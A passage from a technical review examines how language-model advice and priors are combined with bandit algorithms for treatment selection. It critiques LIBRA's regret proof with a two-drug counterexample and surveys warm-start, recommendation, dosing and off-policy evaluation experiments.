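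The limits on consultations and on total regret both rely on a standard counting result, the elliptical potential lemma. Its simplest case has no patient features. The squared width of a drug's confidence interval is then roughly proportional to 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of patients who have taken the drug. Adding up this quantity as one patient after another takes the drug gives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

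which grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. Every patient who takes the drug narrows its interval, so only a limited number of them can take it while the interval is wide.

The lemma therefore applies to the treatments that patients receive. LIBRA consults the language model when the treatment proposed by the bandit has a wide interval, and the patient then receives the model's choice instead. The proof of the consultation limit (Theorem 3.2) wrongly treats the wide interval as belonging to the treatment received. The regret proof (Theorem 3.3) makes a similar mistake when it adds up the interval widths of the bandit's proposals. It uses a limit that Cao and colleagues had proved for the case where patients always receive the treatment the bandit proposes.

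The mistake is harmless if the language model usually recommends the treatment the bandit is unsure about. Otherwise, the interval that led the bandit to consult the model stays as wide as before.

### Two drugs and advice that never changes

Suppose drug A helps 50% of patients and drug B helps 70%, with no patient features to consider. The language model always recommends A. Following its advice instead of giving B loses an average of 0.2 successes per patient, so η is 0.2, and setting Δ to 0.2 meets the paper's condition exactly.

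By the paper's formula, with the same settings as before, the confidence interval width is

2ρ / √(1 + n),

where ρ rises slowly, from 1.96 when nobody has taken the drug to about 2.6 when 675 patients have. An untried drug has an interval 3.9 wide, far wider than the range of possible response rates.

The first patient takes A on the model's advice. The outcome narrows A's interval enough that its upper bound falls below B's, so the bandit proposes B for the second patient. B's interval is 3.9 wide, which is more than 0.2, so LIBRA consults the model and the patient gets A. The outcome narrows A's interval a little more and leaves B's unchanged. This repeats with every later patient, so LIBRA never stops consulting the model, nobody takes B, and regret grows by 0.2 per patient.

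| Patients | Consultations | Claimed limit on consultations | Regret | Claimed limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,200 | 200 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 37,700 | 20,000 | 12,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,200 | 200,000 | 46,000 |

The claimed limits are so loose that LIBRA exceeds them only after more than 30,000 patients, but the comparison with the bandit alone fails much sooner. Once about 675 patients have taken A, A's interval is less than 0.2 wide and its upper bound is below 70%. As long as the true response rates stay inside the intervals, the bandit alone would never choose A again, so its regret could not exceed about 135 responders, however many patients followed. LIBRA's regret passes that figure at about the 675th patient and keeps growing.

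Raising the threshold does not help, because B's interval is wider than any sensible threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. The same problem can arise without a hallucination, since a language model could well keep recommending an established drug if most of the literature predates a better one.

The one-patient guarantee still holds here, since nobody loses more than 0.2. The total loss is also still at most the larger of η and Δ, multiplied by the number of patients. But the claim that LIBRA eventually learns fails. Cao and colleagues appear to have posted only one version of the paper, dated 17 January 2026, and it contains the gap.

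### Ways to close the gap

One repair is to force exploration by having LIBRA give the bandit's proposal to a random tenth of the patients for whom it consults the model. In the example, about 675 patients would have to take B before its interval narrowed to 0.2, which would require about 6,750 patients in all. About 6,100 of them would get A, for a regret of roughly 1,200. Regret would then stop growing, though it would still be far more than the bandit's 135.

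A simpler rule is to cap the number of consultations at, say, 100 and let the bandit choose every treatment after that. Total regret is then at most η × 100 plus the bandit's own limit, because the counting lemma applies to every patient who receives the bandit's proposal. In the example the limit is even tighter. Patients who took A on the model's advice have already narrowed A's interval, so the total number on A still cannot exceed about 675. The cap also reserves the advice for the earliest patients.

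One could also keep LIBRA as it is and assume that the advice covers the uncertain options. If the model recommended drug B for a random 5% of patients, consultations would end after about 13,500 patients, with a regret of about 2,600. But a hospital would have to establish that the model varies its advice in this way, and a model that had never read about drug B would not do so.

*HR-Bandit* (Cao, Gao and Keyvanshokooh, 2024), LIBRA's predecessor, had a better safeguard. Its algorithm is similar but uses a human expert as the adviser, and it accepts the expert's proposal only under two conditions. The upper bound for the expert's proposal must be higher than the lower bound for the bandit's, which rules out treatments that the data have already shown to be worse. The bandit's interval must also be less than ζ times as wide as the interval for the expert's proposal, which rules out treatments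 that are already much better understood than the bandit's choice.

With ζ set to 3, the value in the paper's main experiments, HR-Bandit would follow the advice and give A to 11 patients. By then A's interval would be less than a third as wide as B's, so the algorithm would reject the advice and give B to the twelfth patient.

These conditions also fix the proof. Whenever HR-Bandit follows the adviser, the patient's regret is at most a fixed multiple of the interval width of the treatment received, so the counting lemma applies. Total regret is then of order d√(KT) whatever the quality of the advice, and η need not be known. This guarantee is weaker than "never worse", since at ζ = 3 the bound is about four times the bandit's own. HR-Bandit's separate guarantee that good advice helps also assumes that no interval is ever more than ζ times as wide as another. LIBRA dropped both conditions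 and no longer needs that assumption for its one-patient guarantee, but it lost the protection against advice that never changes.

The simulations in *HR-Bandit* could not have revealed the problem. The simulated expert gave the best answer 90% of the time, or 30% in a harder test, and otherwise chose at random. An adviser that errs at random recommends every treatment now and then, so the bandit keeps receiving data on all of them, which would not happen if the adviser kept repeating the same error. LIBRA's tests include a case study of treating high blood pressure, but good results there would not prove the general guarantee.

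### Learning how far to trust the adviser

If η is known, an algorithm can match LIBRA's regret guarantee without using interval widths. Cutkosky, Dann and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Initial Hints for Free in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, describe a rule called SWITCH that decides once, before the first patient, whether to follow the advice. It multiplies η by the number of patients and compares the product with the bandit's regret limit. If the product is smaller, every patient gets the recommended option. Otherwise, the bandit ignores the advice. In the two-drug example, SWITCH would follow the model in a trial of up to 675 patients and ignore it in a larger one. Its regret stays within the smaller of the two limits, and an estimate of η that is wrong by a constant factor raises that limit by at most the same factor.

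Using advice of unknown quality is harder. For separate treatments, Cutkosky and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Tor Lattimore, who proved a tradeoff between an algorithm's regret compared with always following the hint and its worst-case regret compared with the best treatment. For K treatments and T patients, the product of the two must be at least of order KT. With two drugs and 1,000 patients, that minimum is about 2,000, ignoring constants. An algorithm can keep both regrets at about 45, but if it trusts the hint enough to reduce the first to 10, the second rises to about 200. So no algorithm can take full advantage of a good hint about separate drugs and also lose nothing when the hint is bad, unless it has other information about the hint's quality.

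Cutkosky and colleagues found an exception for options that vary continuously, such as combinations of doses. Their algorithm tries small variations on the recommended option. If the recommendation is the best option, no variation improves on it. If it is not, the results show how far short it falls, and the algorithm can switch to an ordinary bandit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order

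min(ηT + √T, d√T),

without any prior estimate of η. Here η is the loss per patient from the single hint that the algorithm receives at the start. With several hints, for example from different language models, the √T term grows with the number of hints to the power 2/3, so eight hints make it four times as large.

This guarantee requires the options to fill a ball, so that the algorithm can adjust the recommendation slightly in any direction. A doctor choosing between aspirin and heparin has no drug slightly different from aspirin to try. Even with a ball of options, the hint must be very good to be useful. Cutkosky and colleagues prove that a hint losing about d/√T per patient may not improve on the usual regret at all. For ten dimensions and 10,000 patients, that is a loss of about 0.1 per patient, ignoring constants.

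Model selection is a more general approach. It treats the language model and the bandit as competing methods and learns from outcomes which to use. Chen, Zhang and Zhu (2024) tested a version of it in *Efficient Sequential Decision Making with Large Language Models*. For each case, a random draw decides which method chooses, and the bandit learns from the outcome either way. The algorithm then adjusts each method's odds of being selected. A mistake by a method that had a 10% chance of selection counts ten times, to make up for the cases in which that method was not selected. If the bandit's chance of selection falls below 20%, the algorithm raises it back to 20%.

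One test asked which of 311 concepts a passage of text referred to, over 622,000 cases. The language models were tiny by current standards.

| Method | Correct answers | Cases given to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit alone | 11.8% | 0 |
| Language model alone | 12.4% | 622,000 |
| Model selection, bandit's share at least 20% | 17.9% | 89,449 |
| Model selection, no minimum share | 12.4% | 618,551 |

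Without the minimum share, the algorithm behaved much like LIBRA in the two-drug example. The language model did better at first, so the algorithm kept choosing it, and the bandit never had enough chances to improve. A further test showed that the language model's choices were useful training data but could not replace exploration. A bandit trained only on cases that the language model had decided would have scored 6.7%, worse than one that explored for itself. Trained on a mixture of those cases and exploration data, it would have scored 17.5%.

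Measuring the quality of the advice added less than one might expect. Schedules that simply reduced the language model's share over time reached 17.3% and 17.4% with fewer than 20,000 calls, although Chen and colleagues chose the schedules' settings by their final results, which makes the schedules look somewhat better than they would in a new application. Limiting the learned version to 20,000 calls gave 17.5%, so a cap kept most of the benefit in this test.

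The paper gives no regret guarantee for its algorithm, and guarantees for general model selection tend to be weak. Cutkosky and colleagues report that typical results allow regret of order d²√T when a hint is wrong, compared with d√T for a bandit that ignores the hint. With ten dimensions, the first bound is ten times the second. In a hospital, a minimum share of 20% would let an untrained bandit choose the treatment for at least one in five early patients.

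Another option is never to let the language model choose the treatment. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, 2026) uses the model to predict outcomes and leaves the choice to a bandit algorithm that explores. In synthetic tests, this did better than letting the language model pick arms directly. It also did better on real text data when the arms had no meaning the model could use. The names of established drugs do carry such meaning, so the advantage may be smaller in medicine. But the bandit algorithm can still try drug B when the model's predictions favour drug A.

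## Controlled experiments: warm starts with good and corrupted guesses

Whether a warm start helps depends on how far the language model's guess is from the truth, which can't be determined from theory. Researchers have studied this mostly with surveys and recommendation systems, where they can compare simulated answers with real ones, or corrupt the guess on purpose, without harming anyone.

### Training on simulated answers

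Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, introduced pre-training a bandit on a language model's answers. They describe an invented person to the model and ask it to choose between two options as that person would. They present each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer. A linear UCB algorithm trains on the choices from many invented people and many pairs before it is used with real people.

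In their first test, OpenAI's GPT-4o invented 1,000 donors and their "true" preferences among four styles of fundraising email. Pre-training on answers from three other models cut regret over the first 1,000 emails by 14 to 17%. Pre-training on GPT-4o's own answers, which were correct by definition, cut it by only 26%. The test shows that language models agree with one another about donors, which is weak evidence that they are right.

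The second test used a real survey from July 2020, in which 1,970 Americans each chose five times between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. The vaccines differed in features such as efficacy, side effects and country of origin. A warm start with 10,000 simulated respondents lowered regret over the first 1,000 real choices by 19 to 20% compared with a cold start, for each of the four language models used to simulate answers. For GPT-3.5, the reduction shrank from 19% at 1,000 choices to 15% at 2,000 and 8% over the whole survey, as the cold-started bandit caught up.

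Regret here is the number of choices that the bandit predicted wrongly. It includes choices that no algorithm could have predicted, because people with the same recorded characteristics often choose differently. The percentages therefore understate the share of avoidable errors that the warm start removed.

### Spoiling the answers on purpose

Bayley and colleagues reused the vaccine survey to find out how many wrong answers a warm start can tolerate. In one set of tests, they flipped a share of the simulated choices, so that a preference for vaccine A became a preference for B. In another, they replaced a share with random choices. They ran each version ten times. The table shows how much regret the warm start saved compared with a cold start when GPT-4o supplied the answers. Negative numbers mean the warm start did worse.

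| Answers flipped | Regret saved, 1,000 simulated answers | Regret saved, 10,000 simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 60% | −4.8% | −21.5% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

With 30% of the answers flipped, the larger warm start kept about two-thirds of its benefit. At 40% little was left, and at 50% the bandit did worse than if it had started from nothing. Flipping half the answers to a two-way question leaves no information in them, but training on 10,000 such answers gives the bandit a strong prior that a vaccine's features hardly matter, and it needs a lot of real data to overcome that. More simulated answers give the prior more weight, and with 70% flipped, ten times as many did four times as much harm.

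Random replacement looked much safer than flipping. Even with 70% of the answers replaced, the warm start never did clearly worse than a cold one in this survey, and Bayley and colleagues conclude that bandits are comparatively resilient to this kind of error. But most of the difference arises because a random answer to a two-way question matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% of the answers flips only 35% of them. The warm start also still helped in the flipping tests when 35% of the answers were flipped.

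Neither test reproduces the way a language model usually goes wrong. The added errors fell on vaccines and respondents at random, whereas a model that overrates one kind of vaccine will do so for nearly every simulated person, as Bayley and colleagues acknowledge. The 30% figure is therefore not a safety margin. A model could be wrong in far fewer than 30% of its answers and still badly mislead the bandit about one feature or one group of people.

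### When the model's preferences differ from people's

Two other surveys tested patterned errors of this kind that were already in the language model's answers. In one, 1,714 Americans chose which of two hypothetical immigrants to admit. In the other, about 2,100 people chose between holiday destinations in the United States. The table shows the percentage of regret saved by using 10,000 unaltered answers, with 95% confidence intervals.

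| Language model | Vaccines | Immigration | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.5 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5 ± 1.2 | 0.0 ± 2.2 | 2.6 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.6 ± 1.0 | −1.4 ± 2.9 | 0.8 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 7.1 ± 1.2 | 0.2 ± 2.1 | −2.5 ± 2.6 |

Two warm starts, Qwen's on travel and Llama's on immigration, did worse than a cold start. Both intervals include zero, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The strongest evidence is for Qwen on travel with 1,000 simulated answers, where regret rose by 1.4%, give or take 1.0. There is clearer evidence that the gain on vaccines did not generalise. On immigration, none of the four models had a saving statistically distinguishable from zero with 10,000 simulated answers, and with 1,000 the best of them, GPT-4o, saved only 1.8%.

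The prompt's wording may partly explain the travel results. It included a statement that some states had recently passed policies weakening democratic principles, which could have given politics more weight in the simulated answers than in the real ones.

Within each survey, the models with the smallest estimated prior error also reduced regret the most. But estimated error did not predict which surveys a model would help on. Qwen reduced regret on the vaccine survey and not on the travel survey, even though its estimated error was twice as large on vaccines.

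All four models are far weaker than today's best, and newer ones may imitate people better. But an update can also reduce the benefit of a warm start. With 1,000 simulated answers on immigration, the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo available in early 2025 reduced regret by 13%, while the version available that autumn reduced it by 1%. A hospital that had validated a prior from one version would have to either keep using that prior after an update or validate a new one.

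### How many people a guess is worth

A percentage of regret is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly the bandit would have learned anyway. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) instead asked how many people one would have to survey to match the language model. They had a model estimate a person's trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour, and converted these into a prior. They then compared it with priors they fitted to surveys of increasing size, using seven sets of choices about transport, cars, beer and credit cards.

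On all seven datasets, the language model's prior was better than a flat prior at picking the option people chose, by 5 to 40 percentage points. But a small survey soon overtook it. Judged by how often it picked the right option, the prior was equivalent to surveying about six people or fewer on every dataset except beer, where it was equivalent to surveying about 65. Judged by log-loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, it was equivalent to surveying about 6 to 40 people.

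One pair of datasets allowed the prior to be compared across populations, because car buyers in the United States and in three Chinese cities had answered the same questionnaire. For the American buyers, the prior had a better log-loss than a flat one (0.99 against 1.10, where lower is better). For the Chinese buyers, it still picked their choices more often than the flat prior, but it was too confident, so its log-loss was worse (1.15 against 1.10).

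Personal details added little on most datasets. A prior based only on the task description replaced data from about as many surveyed people as one that also used facts such as age and income. In medicine, a similar result would mean that a model can estimate roughly how well a drug works in general but adds little about who should get it.

Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model how sure it was. They had to widen its stated ranges about 16-fold before the algorithm learned from real choices as fast as it did with a fixed, broad prior. Prior weight is inversely proportional to the square of the range, so using the stated ranges unchanged would have given the guess about 250 times too much weight. A prior based on the spread of eight answers to the same question was also far too narrow. Whoever builds the system therefore has to set the prior weight without relying on the model's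 confidence.

### Weighting predictions by past accuracy

Another approach is to let the model's record determine its weight. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, the language model predicts the outcome of the option that the bandit has just chosen, before anyone sees the result. It also predicts what the other options would have produced, and the bandit adds those predictions to its data as fractions of a real observation. The size of the fraction is

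weight = 0.3 × e^(−10E),

where E is a running average of the squared error in the predictions that could be checked. If E is zero, each prediction counts as 0.3 of a real outcome. If E is 0.2, it counts as 0.04.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini on two tasks. One was to recommend one of five news articles to a reader. The other was to decide from a description whether to eat a mushroom. Eating an edible mushroom or leaving a poisonous one gained 5, and eating a poisonous one lost 35. The table gives the regret after a single run of 100 rounds.

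| Version | News | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32 | 265 |
| Generic prompt, constant weight of 0.1 | 35 | 295 |
| Prompt about clicks, constant weight of 0.1 | 26 | – |
| Prompt about clicks, weight set by accuracy | 33 | – |

The generic prompt asked what reward each unchosen option would have produced, and the model tended to give vague, middling answers. Asking instead how likely the reader was to click on each article turned a loss into a 19% gain. In the mushroom task, adding descriptions of the mushrooms to the prompt raised regret further, to 365. The paper concludes that the wording of the prompt matters more than the weighting rule.

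The numbers are too small to establish that. The 19% gain is a difference of six clicks. Only about 38% of the rounds included an article that the reader had clicked, so picking at random would have given a regret of about 30, slightly better than the bandit alone. On mushrooms, the generic prompt added 30 points of regret, less than the 40-point penalty for eating one more poisonous mushroom.

The accuracy-based weighting brought no improvement, which the paper attributes to reducing the model's influence too much. But under the paper's own formula, the reported errors of 0.05 to 0.08 give weights of 0.13 to 0.18, more than the constant weight of 0.1 in the version that worked. A low error was also easy to achieve because clicks were rare. Predicting an 8% chance of a click for every article would have given an error of about 0.07.

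For treatments, this formula would create the opposite problem. If a drug helps half of patients and the model correctly predicts 50% for each, the squared error is 0.25 every time, because each patient either responds or doesn't. The weight falls to 0.025, so a correct forecast has almost no influence on the algorithm. Comparing the model's error with that of a simple forecast, such as the average response rate so far, would avoid this. The formula also starts with E at zero, so the model has the most influence before anyone has checked any of its predictions.

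### A fixed prior and a live test

*LLM-PriorCB* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model only before the first decision. The model estimates each option's outcome from written descriptions, and the method turns these estimates into a separate prior for each option. A UCB algorithm then learns only from real outcomes. On film ratings and a set of tasks for AI assistants, the method had lower regret than a cold-started bandit, the simulated-answers method of Alamdari and colleagues, and a language model that made the choices itself.

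*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* reports the largest test of a prior fixed in advance, which ran for four weeks in March and April 2026 on NAVER WEBTOON, a South Korean online comics platform. The platform shows readers other people's comments to interest them in a comic. The researchers randomly assigned about 595,000 readers to each of three versions. One started every comment with a flat prior. The other two used priors from GPT-4.1 with a weight of about 40 views, one based on how a comment might appeal to men or women and the other on how well it conveyed what was distinctive about the comic.

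| Earlier views of the comment | Change in click rate, gender prior | Change in click rate, content prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | not significant | not significant |
| 10–49 | +9.5% | +7.8% |
| 200 or more | +3.1% | −4.2% |
| All | +1.5% (not significant) | −5.7% |

Neither prior had a detectable effect on a comment's first ten views, where a warm start should matter most, although the data there were sparse. The gains appeared once a comment had at least ten earlier views, which gave the algorithm a little real data. The content prior then hurt performance, and its influence had little chance to fade because the algorithm used only the last seven days of data. The median comment had 12 views in that window, so the prior made up about three-quarters of its estimate.

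The effects also varied by age and gender. The gender prior raised clicks by 14% among boys aged 17 and under but had no significant effect in any group of women or girls. The content prior lowered clicks by 6 to 9% among women aged 18 to 37.

GPT-4.1's estimates were far too high. Its prompt gave 10 to 30% as the typical click rate for comments, but the actual average was 1.8%. This did little damage, because all the estimates were inflated and the algorithm mostly compared new comments with one another. But a new drug often competes with an older one with a known response rate. If the new drug's estimate were inflated, the algorithm would assign patients to it even if the model had ranked all the new drugs correctly.

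### What carries over to medicine

The arithmetic of prior weight is the same for a drug as for a comment, and in both cases a good guess tends to help most early on. But the amount of error a warm start can tolerate depends on the task, the number of simulated cases and the pattern of the mistakes.

Preferences also differ from treatment effects. The people in the vaccine survey could readily say which vaccine they would accept, and language models are trained on a great deal of writing by people with similar opinions, but nobody can tell by introspection which vaccine would protect them better. A model that predicts acceptance well may have learned what people believe about vaccines, including false beliefs. Alamdari and colleagues add that their method recovers the order of the options but not the size of the differences, and that this may not be enough for assigning treatments. A doctor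 weighing a more effective drug against its side effects needs to know how much more effective it is.

A survey answer also gives the bandit more information than a patient's outcome does. If the bandit wrongly predicts that someone will choose vaccine A, the answer shows that they chose B, whereas a patient's failure to respond to one drug doesn't show whether the other would have worked.

The comics platform could update its estimates every hour because clicks arrive within seconds, but medical results take weeks or years, and until they arrive the algorithm has only the prior to rely on. In the simulated opioid trial described earlier, the algorithm typically made 24 choices before the first results came back. The better drug had a 55-point advantage, so a confident prior in its favour would have produced about seven more successes among those patients than an even split. The same confidence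 in the worse drug would have produced about seven fewer. A rule that weights predictions by past accuracy could not have prevented this loss, because there were no results yet to check the predictions against.

Using a quicker outcome in place of the one that matters can also mislead. A treatment that quickly improves a blood test, for example, may not prevent the heart attack that the test is supposed to predict. On the comics platform, the content prior lowered clicks but seemed to raise the share of clicks that led to reading. Multiplying the two rates gives about 7.1 reads per 1,000 views, against 7.5 with the flat prior, so in this case judging by clicks would have led to the right conclusion.

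A dull comment wastes only a moment of a reader's time, but if a patient has a stroke on the wrong drug, switching drugs will not undo the harm. Of the experiments here, only the mushroom task included a loss much larger than the usual gain. In that task, the language model's predictions for the same option varied between −35 and +5 from one round to the next.

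## Experiments on simulated patients and hospital records

A hospital record shows how a patient did on the treatment they received. If an algorithm would have chosen a different treatment, researchers must estimate how the patient would have done on it. Some build a simulator, a statistical model that produces an outcome for any patient and any treatment, and let the algorithm treat simulated patients. Others use only recorded outcomes and give more weight to patients whose doctors chose the treatment the algorithm would have chosen.

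### A blood pressure simulator built from trial records

Cao and colleagues tested LIBRA, which queries a language model only when its bandit's estimates are uncertain, on the treatment of high blood pressure. Their data came from ACCORD, a trial in people with type 2 diabetes. They used 114 patients who took a beta-blocker and 63 who took a combination of three other drugs. Their simulator consisted of two linear regressions, one fitted to each group, that predict blood pressure at the next visit from eight features, including age, smoking, current blood pressure, diet and exercise.

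Each algorithm then handled 500 simulated visits by patients drawn at random from the data. It chose one of the two treatments and, in most cases, also recommended a change in diet and exercise. The combined change could be at most three standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread among the patients. The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Method | Gives lifestyle advice | Average mmHg below 170 | Average simulated blood pressure |
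|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, a standard contextual bandit | No | 44.45 | 125.6 |
| Language model alone | Yes | 45.84 | 124.2 |
| Bandit with lifestyle advice | Yes | 48.28 | 121.7 |
| LIBRA | Yes | 51.14 | 118.9 |

The paper presents the third column as reductions in blood pressure, but it measures them from a fixed reference point of 170 mmHg, not from the patients' starting values, so only the differences between methods are informative. The largest difference is LIBRA's lead of 6.7 mmHg over LinUCB.

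Lifestyle advice can account for all of that lead. In the simulator, improving the diet score by one standard deviation lowers blood pressure by 2.12 mmHg with the beta-blocker and 2.18 with the combination. The same increase in exercise lowers it by 0.48 and 1.02. The best use of the full allowance therefore lowers blood pressure by

3 × √(2.12² + 0.48²) = 6.5 mmHg

with the beta-blocker, and by 7.2 mmHg with the combination. LinUCB can't recommend any of this, so its low score is not evidence that it chose the wrong drugs.

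The language model's drug choices seem to have been poor. On average it recommended 1.1 standard deviations more exercise and a diet score 0.8 higher, which lowers blood pressure by 2.2 to 2.9 mmHg in the simulator. Yet it beat LinUCB by only 1.4 mmHg, so its drug choices were probably about 1 mmHg worse than those of LinUCB, which started with no data. Its lifestyle advice also used less than half the permitted change, and the same mix of diet and exercise at full strength would have lowered blood pressure by 4.9 to 6.3 mmHg. Much of its shortfall therefore came from recommending smaller lifestyle changes than it could have, which a doctor might not regard as a mistake.

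LIBRA recommended a much larger change, raising the diet score by about 2.5 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average patient would have to eat better than 99% of the group, and a patient who already ate well might have to go beyond the top of the scale. Cao and colleagues warn against unrealistic advice, such as telling a sedentary patient to start running five miles a day. LIBRA still had the lowest regret when simulated patients departed from its advice.

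The effect of diet may also be overstated, since the data are observational and patients who eat well may take their tablets more reliably. Doctors chose the drugs, so the two groups may have differed in ways that eight features don't capture. Only 63 patients took the combination, about seven for each coefficient in the regression. The simulator is also linear, which matches LIBRA's assumption about patients.

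The fairest comparison is with the bandit that gives lifestyle advice without a language model, which LIBRA beat by 2.9 mmHg. LIBRA's regret levelled off almost immediately. It also soon stopped consulting the language model, so it avoided the problem in the two-drug example, where the advice never changed. However, this success does not confirm the guarantee that LIBRA never does worse than its bandit, because the condition for the guarantee did not hold. The threshold, Δ, was 1, presumably 1 mmHg, but the language model's advice was on average at least 5.3 mmHg worse than the best choice, so η was above 5.

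Cao and colleagues repeated the study with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. Regret was lower with more advanced language models, although even GPT-5.2 fell short of the best decisions. LIBRA consulted the two newer models about equally often. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

A separate test used synthetic data with 10 treatments and 20 features. A simulated adviser gave the best answer 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. LIBRA did best with a moderate threshold. With a very small threshold, it behaved much like the adviser alone, whose regret keeps growing. This contradicts the claimed guarantee. Even this was an easy test, because the adviser's errors were random.

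### When a pharmacological model supplies the prior

Equations can supply the first guess for some drugs. Shufaro and colleagues simulated a trial of 5-fluorouracil, the chemotherapy drug in their burn-in example, in 10,000 patients. In the first cycle, each patient received the standard dose for their body surface area and gave one blood sample. In each of the next 11 cycles, an algorithm chose among eight doses. Success again meant reaching the target exposure.

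The researchers simulated each patient with a detailed model of how the body distributes and clears the drug. The prior came from a simpler model, which they calibrated on 2,000 other simulated patients and then adjusted to each patient's blood sample. Thompson sampling restarted for each patient, and its only feedback was whether each cycle had succeeded.

| Dosing rule | Successful cycles lost per patient, out of 11 |
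|---|---|
| Thompson sampling without the model | 3.07 |
| Standard dose throughout | 2.97 |
| The model's recommended dose throughout | 1.83 |
| Thompson sampling with the model's prior | 1.66 |

Without a prior, experimenting was slightly worse than never changing the dose, because 11 cycles are too few to compare eight doses. The prior cut the regret of Thompson sampling by 46%, far more than the roughly 10% expected from the regret limits. Most of the gain came from the equations and the blood sample. Keeping to the model's recommended dose saved 1.14 cycles compared with standard dosing, and learning from outcomes saved another 0.17.

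Learning mattered more when the model was wrong. In some tests, the researchers calibrated the model on unrepresentative patients, which made its estimates of how fast people clear the drug inaccurate. Keeping to its recommended dose then lost up to 3.60 cycles, which is worse than standard dosing, while Thompson sampling with the prior lost at most about 1.83. With a much more precise blood test, the model's dose did better, losing 1.20 cycles against 1.36 for Thompson sampling. The algorithm was still experimenting even though there was little left to learn.

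Part of this protection came from a prior that allowed for the model's errors. The researchers used simulated patients to work out how often each dose was best, given the model's recommendation. A language model's recommendations could be corrected in the same way, but this would first require a set of patients whose best treatments were known.

Shufaro and colleagues prefer physically grounded priors partly because people can audit them. A hospital can measure how much its own patients vary in clearing the drug and check whether the model still fits. But the trial did not include a language model, so it provides no evidence about which kind of prior works better.

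The approach needs a known mechanism, and it predicts only how much 5-fluorouracil reaches the blood, not whether the tumour will shrink. The simulation also kept each patient's response the same from cycle to cycle, whereas real exposure varies by about 20% and side effects build up. Shufaro and colleagues say a real system should first rule out high doses for patients who lack the enzyme that clears the drug, but the simulation did not do this.

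### Reading notes and blocking messages

A language model can also help a bandit without recommending treatments. *Prior-informed optimization of treatment recommendation via bandit algorithms* (Nessari and Bozorgi-Amiri, 2025) describes a system for choosing chemotherapy after surgery for stage III colon cancer. The system's language model only turns doctors' notes into tables. Other programs generate synthetic patients from those tables, predict how each patient would do on each regimen, and supply historical cases as the bandit's starting data.

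The better of two small language models, DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, filled in 93.2% of fields correctly on 25 documents, and the other, Llama 3.1, filled in 82.7%. Even at the higher rate, about half of all records with ten fields would contain at least one error if errors were independent. A wrong tumour stage in a table is also harder to notice than an odd treatment recommendation, and the researchers acknowledge that such errors could carry over into the bandit's prior.

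The best bandit earned an average reward of 0.60 to 0.61 over 5,000 simulated patients, compared with 0.20 for choosing at random. The rewards came from the system's own outcome predictions, so the result mainly shows that the bandit could learn what the prediction program had already learned. Those predictions were 84.3% accurate, but the test set mixed real and synthetic patients.

The paper claims that its prior overcomes the cold start, but it doesn't compare the bandit with the same bandit without the prior. The learning curves also cast some doubt on the claim. During tuning, the best algorithm chose almost at random for the first 20 patients, and its average reward sometimes fell to about 0.16. A useful prior should have prevented most of that.

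In another design, the language model can only block what the bandit proposes. *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) simulated an app that encourages people to walk. Each day, Thompson sampling chose between no message, a general message and two messages tailored to the user's situation. If the user had written something like "I twisted my ankle", the language model decided whether the app should still send the message.

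In one setting, the median total reward over ten simulated 50-day studies was 920 with the language model and 623 without it. The version without it never saw the users' notes, so the comparison mostly measures the value of the notes. The simulator generated notes only when a user could not walk, so a simple rule that blocked every message after a note would have been right every time. The language model did slightly worse than this because it sometimes allowed a message after an ambiguous note, such as one about anxiety. Such notes appeared on less than 6% of days.

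The language model's limited role is still attractive for safety because the model cannot introduce a new action, and if it blocks one by mistake, the user misses only one reminder to walk. Withholding a drug can do far more harm, so a medical version would need an acceptable default treatment for patients whose recommended treatment it blocked.

### Estimating results from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of how doctors treated real patients, rather than simulated ones, to estimate how a different treatment rule, or policy, would have performed. Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 20% of a group of similar patients and a low dose to the rest, while a new policy would give the high dose to 80%. A method called importance sampling then counts each patient who received the high dose 0.8/0.2 = 4 times and each patient who received the low dose 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 times. The weighted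 average outcome is the estimate for the new policy.

The weights multiply when treatment involves a series of decisions. If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each step, only one patient in 1,024 will have followed it through ten decisions, and that patient will count 1,024 times. The estimate can then depend on a handful of people, however many are in the database. A common warning sign is the effective sample size,

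(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision.

Another method, fitted Q evaluation, trains a model on the records to predict a patient's eventual outcome if the policy makes every later decision. It uses all the patients but has to extrapolate to treatments that doctors rarely gave. A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods by starting from the model's predictions and correcting them with the weighted errors in recorded cases. In principle it is accurate if either the predictions or the weights are right.

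All three methods can fail if doctors chose treatments for reasons that nobody recorded. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the database, but half are visibly sicker at the bedside. Doctors give the sicker half a high dose, and 60% survive. They give the other half a low dose, and 90% survive, so overall survival is 75%. Off-policy evaluation would estimate that giving everyone the low dose raises survival to 90%, and a larger database would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. If only 40% of the sicker patients would survive on the low dose, overall survival would actually fall to 65%, which means ten more deaths per 100 patients.

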